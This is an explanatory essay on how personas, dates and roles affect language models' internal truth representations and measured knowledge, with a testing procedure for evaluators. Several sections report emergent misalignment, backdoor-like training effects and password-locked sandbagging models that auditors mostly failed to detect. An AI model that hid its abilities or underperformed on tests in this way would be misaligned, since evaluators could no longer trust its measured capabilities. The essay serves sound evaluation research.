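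Training changes the weights, so it could have a deeper effect. Sturgeon and colleagues compared three kinds of training on Llama. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 replies in the character's voice. Character training started from a short description of the character's outlook, taught the model to prefer in-character replies to its own, and then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself. The third kind used bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects too. For that model, the table gives the shift for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible.

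| Training | Shift toward true | Defended false claims when challenged | Reasoned consistently from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The figures for persona fine-tuning and emergent misalignment are changes in the false claims' own scores, while the figure for character training is the lead that believed claims gained over rejected ones in layer 30. In layer 56, that lead was 0.201. More training doesn't explain the large shift in the misaligned model. A model trained on 7,049 replies in the voice of Ada Lovelace, the same number of examples as in the medical data, shifted by 0.17, compared with 0.44 for the misaligned model on the same test.

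The behavioral columns are also less informative than they look. The misaligned model defended falsehoods at high rates in every category, including factual errors whose probe scores had moved by only 0.01. It seems to have become more likely to defend claims of any kind, so its 56% defense rate is weak evidence that it represents the claims as true. Character training led to slightly more defending but a smaller shift in probe scores, which again suggests that defending a claim more often doesn't always mean a model represents it as more true.

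### What the probe might be tracking

One result doesn't fit the view that a role changes only the model's final wording. In layer 56 of Llama, a persona's system prompt lowered a probe's truth scores less for falsehoods the persona would have believed than for those it would have rejected. The difference, which Sturgeon and colleagues call a protection gap, was 0.86 in the probe's raw units and appeared for all 15 personas. If only the wording changed, the probe's scores shouldn't depend on whether Darwin, for example, would have agreed with a claim.

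The size of the gap depends heavily on how it is measured. For persona fine-tuning, it was 0.93 in raw units with the original probe, but within 0.04 of zero on the calibrated scale with a probe retrained on the new model. Part of the gap has little to do with the particular character. In one version of the experiment, the researchers gave Llama no name, only 32 questions and answers about the person's life. The gap was 0.88 with the right person's life, 0.67 with facts from other personas' lives, and 0.33 with encyclopedia-style facts. In Qwen, only the matching biography produced a gap.

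A more basic objection is that the probe may track how likely a statement is in its context instead of whether it is true. When the model plays Darwin, a remark about the aether is more likely than a claim that everyone in 1882 knew to be false. A probe that tracked likelihood would therefore show a protection gap even if the network represented the aether as false throughout. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They trained a second probe to separate falsehoods the persona would believe from those it would reject, and it succeeded 95.2% of the time. Its direction was almost unrelated to that of the truth probe, with a cosine of −0.003, where 1 would mean the same direction. So the truth probe isn't simply detecting what the persona would endorse. This is a good reply to one version of the objection, but the test doesn't cover likelihood in a context, which is a different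 property from endorsement by a persona.

The probe scores are somewhat related to behavior. After persona fine-tuning, the model defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above. The relationship was only slightly weaker when the researchers used the change in each claim's score during training instead of the score itself, so it is not only because plausible claims score higher and are easier to defend.

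The case of the naturalist who denies knowing about DNA differs from the aether case because the statement about DNA is true. Sturgeon and colleagues tested truths that a persona's era rejected, such as germ theory for someone who lived before the 1850s. With a system prompt, the probe did not score these truths lower than truths the era accepted by more than chance could explain. This is the most relevant result for DNA, but it comes from layer 30 of Llama. The researchers trained the probe on plain sentences, and in layers 24 to 30 it could no longer tell true statements from false ones when they were in the chat format. In layer 56, it still ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time. We therefore have better evidence that the model still represents old falsehoods as false when it plays a role than that it still represents modern truths as true.

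A probe also needs a complete statement, such as "DNA carries genetic information", which already contains the answer that a user would ask for. A network might classify that statement as true and still fail to retrieve the fact when asked "What carries genetic information?", much as people can recognize names that they can't recall.

### Conversations that reverse the probe

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, report much larger changes. They fed conversations to Gemma 3, mostly as if the model had taken part in them, then added a yes-or-no question with each possible answer and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". Let φ(*q*, *a*) be a probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, and let *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ be the factual and the non-factual answer. Their measure is

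$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q} \big[\varphi(q, a^{+}) - \varphi(q, a^{-})\big]$$

A negative margin means that the probe rates the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

An ordinary probe's margin turned negative after a user declared "opposite day" and the model gave two reversed answers as examples. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer the model ought to give, which is usually the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, so that it had to find something that stays the same when the instructions reverse the answers.

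Even the improved probe failed in longer role-play. In one conversation, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. By the end, the probe rated wrong answers to questions about chakras as factual, and the model's accuracy on those questions had dropped from 77.8% to zero. On general facts, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, the probe kept working and accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%. So the role changed how the model represented facts about chakras but not most other facts, as would be expected if the role gated access to particular facts.

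But the same pattern appeared in a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, where the probe's scores switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues read this as role-play, not a change in the model's underlying knowledge. The switching shows that the change is temporary, but a gate that opens whenever the role changes would produce the same switching. Lampinen and colleagues also recorded the activations after the answer was already in the text, so they can't tell whether the reversed representation causes wrong answers or only accompanies them.

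It isn't obvious why Sturgeon and colleagues found so little change and Lampinen and colleagues so much. The position of the scored statements probably doesn't explain it. The Llama probe scored statements in the user's message and the Gemma probe scored the model's own answer, but Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements into the model's message. A more promising explanation is that representations change less when the pretense is explicit. They changed much less when Lampinen and colleagues had the model write a science fiction story instead of playing a part. A system prompt that says "You are Charles Darwin" may also mark what follows as a performance, whereas a long conversation gives the model earlier statements of its own to stay consistent with. Scale could matter as well, because the reversal was strongest in the version of Gemma with 27 billion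 parameters and nearly absent in the one with 4 billion. A direct test would replay a long conversation in which the model, as Darwin, argues about heredity, then apply both groups' probes to statements about DNA.

### From represented to usable

A role could also leave the representation of a fact intact but stop it from affecting the answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) shows how that might look, though in a model with no role. It describes a direction in the model's activations that perfectly distinguishes invented names from real ones. When the model is asked for the capital of "Norlandia", its activations mark the country as invented, but a much stronger tendency to copy the start of the name overrides this signal. Removing the signal doesn't change the prediction. If anything, it pushes the model slightly toward making up an answer.

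Truth probes may share this weakness. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), some directions in the activations mark truth across many subjects and others only within one. The general directions detect falsehoods well, but changing activations along the subject-specific ones alters a model's behavior more effectively. This may be because a general probe picks up a mixture of subject-specific signals, and only those specific signals influence the output. If so, a probe trained on a broad set of facts could indicate that a network represents the aether's existence as false without identifying anything the network uses.

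Answers that require the fact are better evidence that the model uses it. On opposite day, Gemma's accuracy on general facts was 11.8%. A model that had lost the facts would have scored about 50% on these yes-or-no questions, so Gemma must have used the right answers to avoid them. Leaks are similar evidence. In Han and colleagues' parametric overrides, a model names a fact that it recognizes its character wouldn't know. GPT-5 also leaked knowledge, since its accuracy on FinDendro hardly changed when the prompt gave a past date. The leaks that Zhang found don't count, because the hidden speech was in the prompt.

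A leak shows that the model used a fact, but only in the answer that contains the leak. When a role-playing model denies a fact and never reveals it, there is no leak to show that the model used the fact. An access gate would be most plausible in these cases.

Probes can help recover the right answer if researchers already know that the model's errors depend on a cue. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" was in the prompt. Simple probes on the middle layers usually still identified the right answer. Measured by how reliably it ranked right answers above wrong ones, the best method closed 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than the probe's training examples. This is about as close as an experiment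 has come to showing an expression gate. However, the researchers trained the models to respond to "Bob", and a role in a prompt may work differently.

### What an access gate would look like

A known mechanism could keep a stored fact out of an answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues studied how two small Gemma 2 models handle questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many components, each active on only a few inputs. One component was active almost only on names the model could recall facts about, such as LeBron James, and another on names it couldn't, such as the invented player Wilson Brown.

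Artificially strengthening the component for unknown names made the smaller model decline to answer nearly every question in the test, and could make it deny knowing about a famous player. Strengthening the component for known names could make it invent details about Wilson Brown. The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base models, yet the components controlled refusals in the chat models, so post-training probably reused a mechanism formed during pretraining.

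Ferrando and colleagues also traced how the refusals relate to recall. Normally, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads then copy an attribute, such as the player's sport, from that token to the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. Strengthening the component for unknown names reduced these later heads' attention to the name. In such a case, the model's "I don't know" response and its failure to retrieve the fact have the same cause.

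This shows that an access gate is possible, but not that roles produce one. The researchers pushed the activations by about twice their usual size, and they didn't test personas. In a follow-up experiment, researchers could ask a model about DNA with and without the naturalist role and record the same component and attention heads. If the role produces an access gate, "DNA" should activate the component for unknown names, and the later heads should attend to "DNA" less. If it produces an expression gate, the model should recall the facts normally and then deny knowing them.

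### How a year selects a fact

Dates in questions are a clearer case, because researchers have traced how those dates affect recall itself. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The correct answer is Real Madrid, but it becomes Juventus if the year is changed to 2020. They tested four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each on facts it answered correctly for at least two different years.

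The researchers first blocked attention to the year from one part of the prompt at a time. Blocking it from the subject, "Cristiano Ronaldo", in the early and middle layers made the right answer less likely. Blocking it from the last word had an effect from the middle layers onward, while blocking it from the words in between made little difference. The year therefore influences the answer along two routes, one through the subject and one directly to the end of the prompt.

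The researchers studied the year's effect on the subject with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. For example, copying the activations at the end of "Ronaldo" from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt makes Real Madrid more likely and Juventus less likely, while answers for other years hardly change. A general signal for "2010", estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of this effect, so most of what the year adds to the subject is specific to that person at that time.

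The direct route acts in later layers. When Niwa and colleagues transferred only the information that the last word takes from the year, they closed 37% to 49% of the difference between the two runs. When they held the MLPs at the last word fixed, the same transfer closed at most about 1%. The information about the year doesn't favor either club until MLPs in the upper layers convert it into a preference.

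To compare the routes, they measured the margin between the logits of the right answer and of an answer for another year. A route's gain *G* is how much the margin grows when only that route has access to the year, compared with when nothing does. The gains were close to additive:

$$G_{\text{subject}} + G_{\text{direct}} \approx G_{\text{both}}$$

The two sides differed by less than 5% in three models and by 7% in the fourth. Together, the routes accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's total effect. The subject route contributed 64% to 75% of the combined gain for questions about who held which office, but 20% to 46% for questions about sports teams.

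The year selects between stored answers, and much of that selection happens during retrieval. The activations at "Ronaldo" can't depend on the later words "played for", because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, yet by that point the year has already changed what the network can recall about Ronaldo. This doesn't fit an expression gate, in which recall would be the same for both years and the year would affect only the final choice of club. The direct route looks more like a late choice of that kind. Neither route is an access gate in the strict sense, because the year strengthens one stored answer against another without making either unavailable.

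A date in a system prompt could in principle use the same routes, since it also comes before the subject, but there are several reasons to doubt that it does so reliably. In Niwa and colleagues' prompts, the year directly qualified the sentence, and five completed examples in the same form came first. A date in a system prompt lacks these cues that the year matters, which may be why Phan and Nguyen found it less effective than a date in the question. Van Adrichem and colleagues also found no consistent path by which the year a model states affects its choice of tense. Niwa and colleagues limit their claims to English and to years placed before the subject.

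Selection might also explain why a pretended cutoff works when the network has stored an earlier answer, such as the previous president, but fails on share prices. This is a conjecture because nobody has traced these routes in a prompt with a pretended cutoff.

### Tracing a single word of a persona

Few studies trace personas in the same way. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) gave models 16 identities that differed in one word, such as "good student", "bad student" and "Asian student", and tested the models on 14,024 MMLU questions. Most of their experiments used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and the rest used models with 1.5 and 3 billion.

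The effects on answers were tiny. On average, the probability of the right answer was 0.27 percentage points lower with the negative identities than with the positive ones. That difference is statistically clear with so many questions, and its direction fits the meaning of the words, but it would barely change an exam score. The racial identities followed no clear pattern.

Poonia and Jain then chose questions that the model answered correctly with one identity and wrongly with another, and copied activations from the correct run into the wrong one, a component at a time. They measured how much the right option gained compared with the average option:

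$$\Delta_r = \Delta \ell_{\text{correct}} - \Delta \bar{\ell}_{ABCD}$$

where ℓ is a logit and Δ is the change that patching causes. The largest effects came from MLPs in the first few layers and attention in the middle layers. Patching the first MLP at the identity word alone worked nearly as well as patching it everywhere. When the two identities meant almost the same thing, as with "good" and "sharp", patching did much less. Poonia and Jain infer that the early MLPs turn the word into a richer representation of the persona, which attention in the middle layers then carries to the answer.

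They also conclude that racial identities hamper the model's reasoning, because patching in activations from a neutral prompt improved its answers. This is weak evidence, since they kept only questions that the model answered correctly with the neutral prompt and incorrectly with the identity, so patching was almost bound to help. On another set of questions, the model would have been right with the identity and wrong with the neutral prompt.

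The main lesson for the two gates is that a persona enters the computation early. This doesn't show that the persona interferes with recall, because it could also be present before the final layers under an expression gate. Poonia and Jain found that the persona influences the answer in the middle layers, but it could be changing which facts the network retrieves or which of the four answer letters it makes more likely. Separating these possibilities would require patching on questions about single facts, with the recall heads already identified.

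Larger models seem to have a compact representation of who is speaking. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default Assistant to a single direction in the activations, and finds that both deliberate prompts and some ordinary conversations can move a model away from the Assistant's end of it. Researchers could also move a model along this direction without changing the prompt. If it then began to miss facts, the added words of a role prompt couldn't be the cause.

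### Self-concepts that come from training

A model can also take on an identity without any cue in its prompt. The best-known harmless example is the model trained on archaic bird names in Betley and colleagues' 2025 paper *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, describe the result as a belief about which century the model is in, while Sturgeon and colleagues describe it as taking on a character from the 1800s. The difference matters because a model that plays a Victorian may still represent modern facts as true throughout, while one whose self-model has changed may not.

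The argument for an expression gate is harder to apply to a model that was trained into its role. With a prompted role, a researcher can delete the prompt and check that the fact returns. With a trained role, the cue is in the weights, so the researcher can only compare the model with its version before training, and training may have damaged the stored fact as well as changing the character. If the model says that the United States has 38 states, that answer alone doesn't show whether the modern number is gated or lost. A prompt that names the present year might bring back the modern answer, which would show that the fact is still stored.

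Evidence from historical personas suggests that the changes inside the network depend on how the model acquired the identity. Persona fine-tuning barely changed the truth probe's direction in layer 30 of Llama, with a cosine of 0.97 between the probes from before and after. Emergent misalignment changed the direction much more, to a cosine of 0.58 in layer 56, and character training changed it to 0.40. After character training, modern truths that the persona's era rejected fell by 0.146 on the calibrated scale relative to truths the era accepted, and the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before.

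This is the best sign so far that a role can affect what a model represents as true in the way the DNA example would require. It isn't conclusive, because the loss appeared only with probes retrained on the new models, not with the original probe, and the denials could be in-character speech. But prompts and light fine-tuning produced no such loss, so findings about prompted roles may not hold for a model whose developers have trained a character into it.

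Developers may not always know that their training data has changed a model's behavior. Ye and colleagues searched automatically for training data that looks ordinary but changes a model's behavior elsewhere. One of their targets was the 19th-century persona. They produced 6,575 such datasets for eight behaviors, most with around 150 examples each. Machine learning researchers who read a sample and predicted a behavior the data would cause were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time.

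## What this means for measuring capability

Most people who test a language model want to know what it can do, but they have only a score from one prompt and can't trace the model's activations.

A high score is good evidence of ability if guessing can't explain it. A low score is much weaker evidence of inability, because it can result from the model's role, a refusal or the wording of the prompt rather than missing knowledge.

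The difference is easy to express as odds. Let *g* be the chance of guessing a question correctly, and let *u* be the chance that a model gets it wrong with this prompt even though it has stored the answer. The effect of one answer on the odds that the model has stored the fact is then

$$\text{right: odds} \times \frac{1-u}{g} \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: odds} \times \frac{u}{1-g}$$

With four options, the chance *g* of guessing correctly is 0.25. Let *u* be the chance that a model answers wrong despite knowing the fact. If *u* is 5%, a wrong answer divides the odds that the model knows the fact by 15, which is strong evidence that the fact is missing. If *u* is 60%, a wrong answer multiplies those odds by 0.8, which hardly changes them. Testers seldom know *u*, and it can be very high. For example, an unneeded tool made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fail on 77% of simple questions.

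One right answer to a four-option question is limited evidence that the model knows the answer, since it multiplies the odds by at most four. Five right answers in a row, with the options shuffled each time, can multiply them by about 1,000. Repeated failures with the same prompt add much less evidence that the model doesn't know the answer, because whatever caused the first failure may cause the others.

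NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide that an international network of government AI institutes wrote for outside evaluators, makes the same point about prompts. If a prompt doesn't suit a model, the result is little evidence of what the model could do with a better one. Evaluators can try more prompts, but this can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is.

### Gaining 20 points by guessing

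Suppose a researcher asks *N* questions with several cues, counting the default prompt as cue 0. Let *x*ᵢ꜀ be 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly with cue *c*, and 0 otherwise. There are three natural ways to turn these results into a score:

$$S_{\text{default}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_{i0} \qquad S_{\text{best}} = \max_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_{ic} \qquad S_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_c x_{ic}$$

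The default score is the share of questions the model answers correctly with the default prompt. The best-cue score is the share it answers correctly with the single cue that works best overall. The any-cue score is the share it answers correctly with at least one cue, even if that cue differs from question to question. The any-cue score is never lower than the best-cue score, which is never lower than the default score.

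Now take an invented model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest. It should guess about 10 of the other 40 correctly, so its default score is about 70%. The researcher tries five cues, and none of them affects what the model knows or uses. If the guesses are independent, the chance of missing a guessed question with all five cues is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. The expected number of questions answered correctly at least once is

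$$60 + 40\,(1 - 0.75^5) \approx 60 + 40 \times 0.763 \approx 90.5$$

The any-cue score is about 20 points above the default score, although no cue helped the model use more of its knowledge. The best-cue score rises much less. The number of lucky guesses has a standard deviation of about 2.7 across cues, so the best of five scores should be about 3 points above average.

A real model's guesses under different cues aren't fully independent. A model that tends to pick option B whenever it is unsure may make the same guess with every cue. The last column of the table gives the extreme case, where the guesses are all the same, and a real model would be somewhere between that and full independence.

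| Score | Independent guesses | Same guess with every cue |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 70% | 70% |
| Best cue | about 73% | 70% |
| Right with any cue | 90.5% | 70% |
| Right with every cue | 60.0% | 70% |

Counting only the questions the model answers correctly with every cue excludes most lucky guesses and gives a result close to the true figure of 60. But the result will be too low if one of the cues suppresses answers. For example, adding a cue that tells the model to play a two-year-old could bring it close to zero.

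These scores also differ when researchers repeat a test without changing the prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks in which a model operates office and business software. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 79.9% of the tasks in an average trial, 88.0% in at least one of three trials and 71.3% in all three. A researcher who gave the model a different role in each trial and reported only the any-cue score could have attributed to the roles an 8-point gain that repetition alone would have produced.

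A model is very unlikely to complete a Toolathlon task of 20 or more steps by guessing, so one success is evidence that it can do the task, even if not reliably. On the invented four-option exam, by contrast, one success in five is about what guessing would produce.

### Separating unlocked knowledge from luck

Researchers can correct the best-cue score by choosing the cue on one set of questions and reporting its score on a held-out set. For the invented model, the winning cue's 3-point lead would disappear, and the model would score about 70% on that set.

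The any-cue score needs a different check because the cue can differ between questions. In the example, the model got about 20 questions wrong with the default prompt but right with some other cue. The researcher can reword those questions, shuffle their options, and ask each one again with the cue that worked. The model would get about five of the 20 right if it had been guessing, and nearly all of them right if the cues had helped it recall the facts.

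A comparison between two prompts should also be paired, meaning that it considers the same questions one by one. Let *b* be the number of questions that the model gets right only with the cue, and *c* the number it gets right only without it. McNemar's test ignores the questions on which the prompts agree and asks whether *b* and *c* differ by more than chance would explain:

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

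If the cue has no effect, *z* will usually be between −2 and 2. Suppose a cue raises the score by 10 points on 100 questions. If it corrects 12 answers and makes two others wrong, *z* is 2.7 and the gain is probably real. The same gain is weaker evidence if the cue corrects 25 answers and makes 15 others wrong, because *z* is then only 1.6. Even when nothing has changed, the invented model would switch between right and wrong on about 15 questions.

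Pairing also makes the test more sensitive. For the invented model, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. A researcher who treated the scores as coming from two unrelated sets of questions would estimate it at 6.5 points, and would need nearly three times as many questions to detect the same effect.

Even so, 100 questions may be too few to detect a real effect. Suppose the model has stored 10 of the 40 answers it seemed to be guessing, and one cue makes it use all 10. Its expected score rises from 70% to 77.5%, but *z* will be around 2, so the researcher would miss the effect about half the time. Five trials per question with shuffled options would reduce the noise from guessing and bring the gain to about 4.6 standard deviations. But more trials make the result more precise only for the facts in the test, so they don't replace more questions.

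A gain that passes these checks could still be interference, so the comparison also needs several neutral prompts of equal length, since any single one might work unusually well or badly with that model. A calendar date is a convenient neutral cue for questions unrelated to time, and there are many to try.

### A year of irrelevant dates

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with each day of 2024 as the date in the system prompt, changing nothing else. They used six datasets: the exams MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science) and ARC-Challenge (school science), GSM8K (mathematics word problems), HumanEval (short Python functions) and a set of sentences to translate from English. They used a language model to check for questions whose answer depended on the date, and it flagged none.

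The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst dates, in percentage points.

| Test | Average of nine models | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| MMLU | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| GPQA | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| HumanEval | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| GSM8K | 7.8 | 14.4 |

These differences changed which of the nine models had the best MMLU score. It was Qwen3-Next when the stated date was June 26, 2024, and GPT-OSS-120B when the date was June 27.

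Accuracy showed no common trend over the year. When the researchers compared two models on the same test, or one model on two tests, both scores moved in the same direction on 51% of dates, where chance would give 50%. Even models from the same family didn't share good and bad dates. If the date had changed which knowledge the models used, some pattern should have appeared. For example, a model that acted as if it were living earlier in the year might have done consistently worse with early dates.

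The exam scores are consistent with interference. Removing the date gave scores within the range that the various dates had produced. In Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU scores varied as much across six wordings of the system prompt as they did across dates, and nearly as much when the answer options were shuffled.

The affected answers were mostly ones the model was unsure of. On MMLU questions where Llama-3.1-8B's answer changed with the date, it gave its chosen option an average probability of 42%, compared with 84% on the other questions. When two options are almost tied, a small change anywhere in the prompt can decide between them. Confidence isn't a perfect guide to which answers will change, though, because Gemma-3-4B averaged 89% confidence even on answers that did.

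These small changes can have larger effects in longer answers. On GSM8K, a model writes out its working, and a different word early on can change the later steps and the result. Asking Llama to reason step by step on MMLU also made it more sensitive to the date. Showing the models five solved examples only reduced the average exam difference from 2.5 to 2.3 points.

The gap between the best and worst of 366 dates is much larger than the error a researcher should expect on an ordinary day. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.78%. With accuracy around 67%, the standard deviation is about half a percentage point. Two dates chosen at random would typically differ by 0.6 points, while the best and worst were 2.1 points apart. If scores varied at random with this standard deviation and followed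 a bell curve, the best and worst of 366 scores would be about 3 points apart, so the observed gap isn't evidence that any date was special.

Small tests exaggerate the effect further. Eight of the nine GSM8K gaps are multiples of 1/132, which suggests that the researchers used about a tenth of the 1,319 problems. If so, each changed answer would move the score by 0.76 points. A larger sample would probably produce smaller gaps, since errors caused by interference partly cancel out.

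The researchers also tested GPT-5.1 for a week in December 2025 with an empty system prompt, relying on the company's servers to add the date. Its GPQA score varied by up to 4 points over the week, or about eight of the 198 questions, but two runs on the same day always gave the same score. The date is a plausible cause, though the company could also have changed something else between days.

These results are a useful baseline for studies of roles. A researcher who tested 366 job titles instead of the 366 dates and reported only the best one could find a gain of several points, even if none of it came from expertise.

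### What evaluators do and disclose

In early 2026, the US standards agency NIST requested comments on draft guidance for this kind of testing. The request, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, avoid data leakage and report both positive and negative results. It also asks them to try every prompting method that could improve a model's performance. This matters because, according to the institute, elicitation can improve performance as much as five to 20 times more training compute would.

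Under NAAIMES, evaluators should always score every model's answers the same way, but they may use different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance. Those who refine a prompt over several runs should record each change, the reason for it and its effect. NAAIMES also warns that elicitation can overfit, which is the problem with the best-cue score, because a prompt can suit one set of questions by chance and do no better on the next.

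AI companies describe their elicitation in varying detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to fine-tune models, optimize prompts and connect whatever tools maximize performance, with as much effort as a likely attacker could put in. The reviewers scored this commitment 75% and asked for specifics, such as how much compute the developer would use for fine-tuning.

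Anthropic's system card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights but have different safeguards. Its capability tests normally use maximum reasoning effort and default sampling settings, with results averaged over five trials. The description of this setup doesn't mention a system prompt or a date. For the health and multilingual tests, the card states that no model had a "customized" system prompt, but not whether there was a standard one or whether it included the date. Another researcher therefore couldn't be sure of reproducing the same conditions.

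The card is more explicit about refusals. Refusals had lowered the scores on some tests of biological risk, so Anthropic reported several results from an earlier version of the model without the training that makes it refuse. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. On a test of computer use, Anthropic kept Fable 5.1's safeguards on and scored any task they interrupted as zero. Both choices make sense, because the biology tests measure what the underlying model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, while the computer test measures what customers get.

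In FrontierCode, a programming test, Fable 5.1 lost points for making small changes that nobody had requested. An instruction to be brief reduced these changes, but Anthropic still published the score from the official prompt. This keeps the comparison with other models fair, though the model could probably score somewhat higher with the instruction.

A system prompt matters even more when the test measures refusals. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), adding the company's refusal policy to the system prompt made the model refuse far more harmful requests. A refusal rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and readers need to see that prompt to interpret the rate.

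Roles have modest effects compared with tools. Fable 5.1 answered 42.6% of questions about specialized charts correctly when it could only look at the images, and 86.2% when it could also crop them and run code. An evaluator who wants to find the limits of a model's abilities will usually learn more by giving it suitable tools than by giving it another job title. However, tools such as web search are unsuitable for tests of stored knowledge, because the model could look up the answers.

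### When prompting is not enough

Prompting can fail to reveal abilities that a model deliberately hides. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.3-70B to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. The password had to raise accuracy on 100 questions by at least 10 points, pass McNemar's test, and give no hint about the task. A separate team then spent 160 hours trying to identify the underperforming models among five, using prompting, transcripts and probes, but classified only one of the five correctly.

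Training was much better at eliciting ability. A single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every underperforming model. One example can't teach a model the answers to a whole exam, so the recovered answers must have depended largely on abilities it already had. The same training sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models too, so a gain doesn't prove that a model was hiding ability. But someone who only wants to measure ability can use the higher score either way.

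A demonstration restored the hidden ability only if it matched the test. Training on other tasks didn't restore it, and neither did training against refusals. An earlier study, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), had more success with demonstrations that covered only part of the subject. It also found that rewarding good answers often worked when no demonstrations were available, though less reliably.

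Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. Fine-tuning matters most when the default Assistant fails and no prompt helps.

### A testing procedure

The evidence on roles, dates and refusals suggests the following procedure for testing factual knowledge.

1. Decide what the result has to support. To find out what users will get, test the model with its real system prompt, date and safeguards, and report the default score. To find out what the model knows, also try to elicit better answers. A claim that the model lacks some knowledge needs the most elicitation.
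2. Write down the cues, neutral prompts, scoring rules and number of trials before seeing any results. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a protocol for registering such plans in advance. A fixed plan makes it harder to test many roles and report only the one that worked.
3. Save the complete text that the model receives, including anything its chat template adds. If a company runs the model, ask the model for today's date with an empty system prompt and compare the number of tokens billed with the length of the question. These checks can reveal hidden text, though passing them doesn't rule it out.
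4. Remove the date or keep it fixed if the facts don't change over time, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend, and report which. For facts that do change, put the date in the question, because models often give outdated answers when the date is only in the system prompt.
5. Write several questions about each fact and divide the facts into two groups, one for choosing cues and one held out. Dividing the questions instead could put two versions of the same fact in different groups, so the second group would no longer be a fresh test.
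6. Run the default prompt, the roles and several neutral prompts of equal length on the first group, with repeated trials and shuffled options. A role shouldn't name the answer, describe the topic more precisely than the question does or tell the model to make mistakes. Any of these would change more than the identity.
7. Count right answers, wrong answers and each kind of non-answer separately. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than its predecessor and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, which a single accuracy figure would hide. When a model says that it doesn't know, follow up with a forced choice, since models can often pick out facts they deny knowing.
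8. Test the best role on the held-out facts and compare it question by question with both the default and the neutral prompts. If it beats the default but not the neutral prompts, there is no evidence that the identity helped.
9. If the model still fails and the result matters, fine-tune a copy on a few correct demonstrations and test it on other facts. Keep the demonstrations few and unrelated to the test answers, so that the training can't supply the missing knowledge.
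10. Report a failure together with the effort behind it, such as "below 30% with the default prompt, eight roles and fine-tuning on 16 examples". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a harmful capability. The same caution applies to a missing fact, because another prompt or another demonstration might still bring it out.
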